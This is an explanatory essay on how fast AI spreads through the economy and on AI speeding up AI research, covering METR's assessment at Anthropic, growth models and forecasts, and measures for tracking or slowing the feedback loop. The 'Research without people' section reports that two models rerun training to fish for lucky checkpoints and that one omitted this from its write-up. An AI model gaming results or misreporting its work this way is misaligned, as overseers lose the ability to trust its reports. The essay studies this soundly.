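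1. Inventing a method, turning it into a product, adopting the product and reorganising around it are separate stages.
2. AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers create it.
3. Deployment moves at the speed at which people learn, organisations change and governments act.
4. Better AI does not remove these limits, because they lie outside the AI system.

If all four hold, effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance very fast, and governments will have many chances to shape them.

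In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. People who use one to make simple apps are early adopters, and extreme personalisation, perhaps with software made for each user, would be a later adaptation. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives evidence of the gap between method and product. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly any ChatGPT users had chosen one. Then GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. The example supports the first premise but also shows how quickly a developer can remove a barrier once it finds the right product.

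The second premise is weaker than it looks. When a developer uses a model internally, that counts as deployment, and the later stages can be very short because the people who built the model also decide how to use it.

The guide's best example for the third premise is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. The obstacle was getting many institutions to change together, and a better computer would not have solved that. But some institutions change faster than others, so a theory based on air traffic control may fit hospitals much better than advertising agencies.

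The fourth premise matters most because it extends the theory to AI far more capable than today's. It also makes the theory hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the theory. But they do make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

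Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between capability and effect. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median forecast for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. That second date was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, so it is an unreliable basis for planning.

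### The case for faster adoption

Critics object that the comparison with electricity treats AI as a tool, when it may soon be more like a worker. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors before they saw much benefit, but an AI agent that can use a computer can join an existing team without such changes, reading the same files and taking instructions in ordinary language. Once an agent has learned a job, a company can run a thousand copies of it. Agents could also do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases or training staff. If established companies are slow to adopt AI, new ones that employ mostly AI could undercut them.

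The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly technologies spread. A later reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be true but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

The Tennessee trial offers some evidence on this dispute. Students rarely used the tutor, even though it was free and on the screen during compulsory lessons. But a tutor depends on students being willing to ask for help, whereas an agent can finish a task without a prompt at every step. Agents that need little supervision could therefore spread faster than the trial suggests.

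Capable AI systems would still need employers to trust them. An employer has to know who is liable for a mistake, and in some professions the law requires a licensed person to sign the work. Much of what experienced employees know is also not written down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the tasks easiest to turn into benchmarks are the least like professional work, so benchmarks lead AI researchers to overestimate how much of a job a model can do. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks hardly changed between March and October 2026, which is consistent with this argument. An employer who has to check all of a model's work saves less than the model's success rate suggests.

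### Jobs, layoffs and productivity

If employers could simply replace people with AI workers, employment in exposed occupations should fall soon after models can do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies instead that capabilities should improve long before employment and productivity change much.

So far, the national figures fit the slower view better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment. A year later, Furman still considered the productivity gains small, although models could by then complete far longer tasks.

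The weaker demand for early-career workers noted in the safety report gives some support to the faster view. An effect would probably appear there first, because employers can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone or reorganising work. But companies also hire fewer juniors when interest rates rise or when they hired too many a few years earlier, so the timing alone doesn't establish that AI was the cause.

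Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are even harder to interpret, because they rely on what employers say. A company that overspent may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. The counts also leave out people who would otherwise have been hired, and new jobs elsewhere.

Comparing white-collar employment with its earlier trend captures hires that were never made, but the estimate depends on which trend is used. In an invented example, an occupation has stayed at a million jobs for three years. If it would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, about 61,000 jobs are missing, but at 1% a year the shortfall is about 30,000. The comparison also doesn't identify why growth stopped. Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times would provide better evidence.

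Large gains for individual workers can also add very little to national productivity. Suppose AI cuts the time software developers spend on certain tasks by a quarter, those tasks make up 40% of their work, and half of developers use AI. Developers then save an average of 5% of their time (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5). If they earn 2% of all wages, the saving for the economy is 0.1%. The quarter is in line with the studies in the safety report, and the other figures are assumptions. The saving would grow quickly if AI helped with more tasks in more occupations, so a small effect today is not evidence that the effect will still be small in five years.

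Working faster with AI does not necessarily make people more productive, because the quality of their work can fall. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkey. Researchers gave some of the teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant, which they used mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. These teachers' students became slightly less motivated. Their exam results did not change on average, but results fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that weaker teachers used the AI's material unchanged while stronger ones revised it, but the researchers didn't observe any lessons to confirm this.

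### One score for many communities

An average can hide such losses in any test of AI. Diaz and Madaio (2023) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that the problem gets worse as AI systems grow. A test reflects the people whose data went into it. Larger data sets and user bases include more communities, which may want different things from a model, so a single measure of performance is more likely to conflict with what some users value.

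Diaz and Madaio are mainly concerned with cases in which people disagree about what counts as good. In India, for example, fairness involves caste and religion in ways that tests designed around American law do not cover. People from different groups also disagree about which comments are hateful, so a filter that one group finds accurate may silence another. This concern goes further than the familiar complaint that a system makes more errors for some groups. When speech recognition works less well for African American speakers, for instance, everyone still agrees what a correct transcript is.

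The average can mislead. In a simple example, group A makes up 90% of users and group B 10%. Group A wrote the test, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the groups disagree about the right answer to some of them. A new model scores 90% on the undisputed questions, up from the previous model's 80%. On the disputed ones, it gives A's answer 95% of the time, up from 70%, so it gives B's answer 5% of the time, down from 30%.

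| Share of questions in dispute | Score by A's standard | Score by B's standard | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% → 91% | 70% → 73% | 77% → 89% |
| 40% | 76% → 92% | 60% → 56% | 74% → 88% |

Both groups gain when 20% of the questions are in dispute, and the average rises by 12 points. At 40%, the average rises by 14 points, but group B is worse off. Group B loses whenever more than about 29% are in dispute.

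A defender of scaling can therefore reply that people agree on most of what they want from a model. Nearly everyone prefers working code and correct sums. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four of 57 exam subjects, although results by subject don't show how well a model serves different communities. Better models can also reach people whom older software missed. Barshay describes an AI tutor called Goblins that could speak Spanish and six other languages. Half of the 6,000 Arizona middle-school students with access to it practised regularly, including some who are often hard to engage, such as those still learning English.

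Diaz and Madaio cite several studies in which larger models or data sets gave worse results. Studies from 2021 found that larger language models produced more toxic text and less truthful answers. A later study found that image models trained on a larger data set were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminals. The 2021 results predate ChatGPT, and developers now train models to avoid such answers. But that training relies on people to judge which answers are good, and in the projects Diaz and Madaio examined, those people were mostly in the United States.

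The evidence on languages is mixed. Adding languages to a model of fixed size makes it worse at all of them, especially those with little text. The cause is limited capacity, so a larger model should help.

The paper's title also claims too much. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on fixed test texts, and the curves they found hold whether or not people agree on what a good answer is. Diaz and Madaio mainly dispute the further claim that a model with a better score is better for everyone, and the tutoring trials support them on this. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google estimates that a student one SD below the average gained about 0.06 SD, while a student one SD above it gained 0.45 SD. At Maryland, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

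### Forecasts and rules for effects

Forecasts of AI capabilities have been poor predictors of AI's effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, made forecasts about AI in 2026. According to the guide, his technical predictions were very accurate, but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Oreopoulos and Low want forecasts for AI tutoring to start from how students actually use it. Employment forecasts would similarly need data on which tasks companies hand over to AI, how much checking they still do, and whether they have changed their hiring. Companies hold most of this data, so a government that wants better forecasts may have to survey companies.

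Rules about the effects of AI should also apply mostly where people use it, since similar tools helped students in one place and perhaps harmed them in another. A limit on the model would have applied equally to both. Schools, hospitals and banks already have regulators who can require a trial before a wide rollout. The University of Maryland held a trial voluntarily when its provost asked Jing Liu to study the assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students.

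Liability law covers harm that no regulator foresaw. If a company must pay for its AI agent's mistakes, it has a reason to supervise the agent or keep it away from work it does badly. But courts need an identifiable victim and cause, so liability is less useful for harm that will probably go unnoticed, such as a student learning slightly less than she might have.

Narayanan and Kapoor prioritise resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb harm and recover quickly instead of trying to predict it. They point out that chatbot companions and the delusions some users develop surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had expected did not happen. Resilience works less well for harm that nobody can undo, and it does not justify waiting to act. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, their case against certain AI laws does not apply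 to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

Diaz and Madaio want the people affected by a system to help decide what it should do well. Developers could then report results for each group by that group's own standard and pay particular attention to the worst-off. This is practical for a school or a town, and the instructors in Li and colleagues' work did something similar for their own classes. Methods such as town halls and design workshops were made for groups of that size, and nobody has shown how to run one for a billion users. Some demands will also conflict, and some groups will want a model to express contempt for others. Someone still has to choose between these demands, and at present the developer usually does.

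## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models. A capable model can write code, run experiments and check results for the people who train the next one, so scaling produces models that help with further scaling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme form of this trend as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable. But AI can speed up research long before then, while people still choose the questions and check the answers.

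Analysts using this approach track how fast AI research moves and how much of it AI does. Most forecasts of compute or capability assume a steady growth rate, but better AI may raise that rate by speeding up research. For a regulator, the important moment may then be when a company first uses a model internally, which can be months before its release.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Economists often model research with an equation of this form:

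dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of methods, dA/dt is how fast that level rises, E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder it gets to find the next improvement as methods advance. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

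growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

If effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as methods improve. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

Suppose that AI does the research, so that effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress is faster than exponential. If the two are equal, progress is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress continues but is slower than exponential. The table shows the level of methods in each case, starting from 1 with an initial growth rate that would double it every year.

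| Years | λ − β = −0.25 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 16 | 113 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 | 3,100 |

In the last column, the formula reaches infinity after 5.8 years. No real quantity can do that, so some limit missing from the formula would have to slow the growth before then. After one year, the three cases are still so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference.

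Past data give a rough estimate of the ratio of λ to β. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of effort. If a field's research effort doubled every year and its efficiency tripled, the ratio would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, which is enough for runaway growth. If effort tripled and efficiency only doubled, the ratio would be about 0.63, which is too low. The estimate therefore depends on the growth of research effort, which nobody has a good way to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published by METR in July 2026, also examines whether the feedback could sustain itself.

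Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. One way to include this is to write effort as

E = A^α × K^(1−α)

where K is the compute available for experiments and α is the weight of thinking and coding relative to compute. If K does not grow, the growth rate is proportional to A^(αλ−β), so runaway growth needs αλ to be larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, progress runs away if experiments need no compute (α = 1). If compute matters as much as labour (α = 0.5), αλ is only 0.3, and progress slows down.

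Even this version may be too optimistic, because it lets extra labour make up for missing chips. If every idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test, a million AI researchers would only spend longer waiting for compute. But better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, so many experiments would need less of it. They help less with innovations whose benefits appear only in large runs, such as those Gundlach and colleagues identified.

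### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training compute, headcount, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

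METR's public case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's index of capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company made about two years of its earlier progress in one. The estimate varies a good deal with the method:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for October 2026 | About 2× (1.3× to 3× would not surprise it) |
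| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4× |
| AECI, allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4× |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would overstate their models' abilities relative to Anthropic's.

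The last row comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores are the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and that METR's conclusion rests largely on the redacted part. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check his claim without the redacted material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

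METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have multiplied it by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The timing is consistent with this estimate, because the scores began to climb faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes also played a large part at that time.

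Progress also accelerated when reasoning models appeared, even though AI had contributed little to the speed-up. Epoch AI found both a one-off jump in scores and a faster trend. A new training method can therefore look much like a feedback loop on a chart of capability scores.

METR also measured progress only on tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The measurements could also understate the change. Progress in mathematics test scores has hardly sped up, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

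### Why twelvefold productivity means little

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

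People are often wrong about how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 programming tasks, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19% (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to doubt self-reports. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. When staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that the model had sped up their work by a factor of about 1.55.

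Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the company as a whole could speed up much less. Suppose that 60% of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and 40% on waiting for training runs. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6/12, or 45%, of the original time, so it goes only 2.2 times as fast.

OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team of ten would shrink to six to keep its agents, each remaining person is worth about 1.7 people without agents. The choice was hypothetical and the survey covered a different company, but the result is far closer to METR's estimate than to the twelvefold gain.

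Counts of code look more objective. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, research would speed up by less than that, because it also needs compute.

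According to the automation index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used in the index, and they may share Claude's blind spots about what counts as finished research.

The share of research work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and changed nothing else, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, which would increase the speedup. But Claude probably leads the easier projects, and those may contribute less to the next model than their share of the work suggests.

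### Research without people

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can do a whole research project alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new method for training models after pretraining. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO before.

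Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol's achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and leaving out improvements from lucky reruns, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

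Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up. If people have to check every claim of this kind, AI research saves them much less time than its volume suggests.

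SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

These results are consistent with METR's. At Anthropic, people choose the problems, notice bad results and pass the rest to AI. One researcher there said people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A model can be very useful in this arrangement even if it is poor at judging its own work. METR reported that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

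The two findings have different implications for what happens next. If models stayed as weak at independent research as Epoch AI found them, human judgement would limit further acceleration. But the test covers a single invention, and the two models that did not know the answer were already out of date when Epoch AI published the test. Anthropic's internal models are also stronger than its public ones. Repeating the test with several unpublished inventions would show whether independent research is improving as fast as assisted research.

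### The case for runaway acceleration

Most people in the field accept that AI now helps with AI research, but they disagree about what this will lead to. CSET, which held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, contrasts observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration with others who see only a mundane extension of existing software tools. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of the widespread belief in a "fast takeoff".

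A runaway needs four things to be true. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24%. But they are not independent, because a much more capable AI would make several of them more likely at once.

For a very large speed-up, AI must be able to do nearly all of the research, because the remaining human work limits the pace. If people must still do 10% of the work, and do it no faster, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Those who expect such a speed-up reply that the human share is shrinking quickly. At Anthropic, it fell from over 99% to 74% in six months, by the company's own index. They add that a tenfold speed-up would already be extreme. They are right that this would matter a great deal, but six months of a company's own ratings are thin evidence that AI will also be able to do the last and hardest tasks.

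For AI to speed up AI research, more research labour must also lead to faster progress when chips are scarce. Adding agents does not shorten a 90-day training run. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and compute, including compute for experiments, and saw no significant one for the next 12 months. However, it is not confident in this view, which changed several times as it received more information. AI could also make better use of the same chips by choosing better experiments, but the public has little information about this because Anthropic redacted most of the analysis.

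Better methods must then improve AI researchers faster than new ideas become harder to find, so that λ exceeds β. Sceptics can accept everything METR found and still deny this, because coding agents may have doubled the pace only once, which would make progress faster without making it keep accelerating. 80,000 Hours describes continued acceleration, in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Eight years of progress would then take 22.5 months, compared with four years at a constant double speed. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns and thinks the speed-up could be growing. But the faster period has lasted only a year, which is too short to distinguish continuing acceleration from a single increase in pace.

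Finally, faster progress on tests has to lead to faster progress in abilities that matter. Much real work has no clear score, and physical experiments and organisational change take time. These limits are a good objection to forecasts of sudden economic change, but a weaker one to forecasts of danger, because some of the most dangerous abilities are easy to score. A program can check whether an agent has broken into a computer, so automated research could improve hacking long before it improves hospital management.

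### A faster forecast and a slower one

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updates its forecasts every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts but adopted a new preferred method. This method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one. It replaces an approach based on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have.

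The forecasts then changed within five days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in their 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a lot. This means a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the report, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only even odds of this by the end of 2028. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

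Suppose, for illustration, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every six months. A speed-up of 1.7 then becomes 2.4 after six months, 3.8 after a year and 6.6 after 18 months. If METR had estimated the total acceleration at 1.3-fold, AI's part would be about 1.23, and each of those levels would come about ten months later. With a threefold estimate, they would come about five or six months earlier. The range of METR's estimate therefore shifts the dates by well over a year, even with the doubling time fixed.

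Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and thinks some people are overreacting. He also says the report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. A forecaster who had believed the companies would have had little reason to change their forecast in November.

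The model behind Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 forecast, by contrast, rules out runaway growth driven by software alone, because better algorithms in that model depend on growing compute. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, and the model implies that the growth of one is proportional to the growth of the other.

Under this assumption, a slowdown in compute growth would quickly slow the growth of horizons. If compute growth fell from fivefold a year to 1.75-fold, about what the projections for electricity and spending allow, horizons would grow at 35% of their previous rate on a logarithmic scale. Their doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 10 months. Going from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take a year would require almost five years instead of 20 months.

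METR's finding is a problem for this model. If Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before, progress is no longer proportional to compute growth. AI labour was negligible for most of 2019 to 2025, so data from those years could not have shown its effect. The model may still be right about later years if AI researchers eventually run out of new ways to use existing chips better. A forecaster could look for evidence of this by checking how much extra progress a company gets from adding agents while its compute for experiments stays the same.

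### Measuring the loop and slowing it

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Companies now choose their own indicators. Anthropic publishes the share of work that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes the rate at which agents complete research tasks. A common set would need to define what counts as a task, as AI leading the work, and as success. Otherwise, a company could lower its automation figure by having a person approve each step.

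The median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. Companies need records of this spending anyway, but the records show only how much AI labour goes into research, not what that labour produces. A regulator would therefore also need a measure of progress that includes unreleased models. Companies could give commercially sensitive figures to an auditor or a government office instead of publishing them.

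Such measurements are hard to act on, as Anthropic's threshold for itself of two years of progress in one shows. Its August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since written in its stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, and is considering what follows.

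The AECI data gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they could not show whether the true figure was above or below two. A threshold of this kind needs a rule for handling uncertainty. A company could, for example, strengthen its safeguards once the upper end of the interval passes the limit, though this would sometimes mean spending money and time too early. If it waited for the lower end to pass, the acceleration would probably have been under way for months.

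Outside evaluators can reduce the need to trust a company's own figures, but METR's position at Anthropic was weak in some ways. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Mother Jones contrasts the arrangement with the much stricter independence expected of bank examiners. A law could give evaluators a right of access. Zvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena what Anthropic knows.

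Companies can also slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, but it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

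Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. A long delay can have such a small effect because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and can use them in the delayed run, and because other companies carry on. A pause in pretraining therefore gives the company time to prepare but hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive for everyone else. To slow the feedback, the pause would also have to limit the research or the use of AI in it.

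Anthropic is experimenting with a small version of this. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The company can test the model during those two weeks while its researchers keep working with the previous one. At present the wait causes little delay. If a new generation takes 60 days, the wait lengthens the cycle by 23%. But if AI cut the cycle to 14 days, the wait would double it, and further automation could not bring a generation below two weeks. It would then matter a great deal whether other companies had adopted the same rule.
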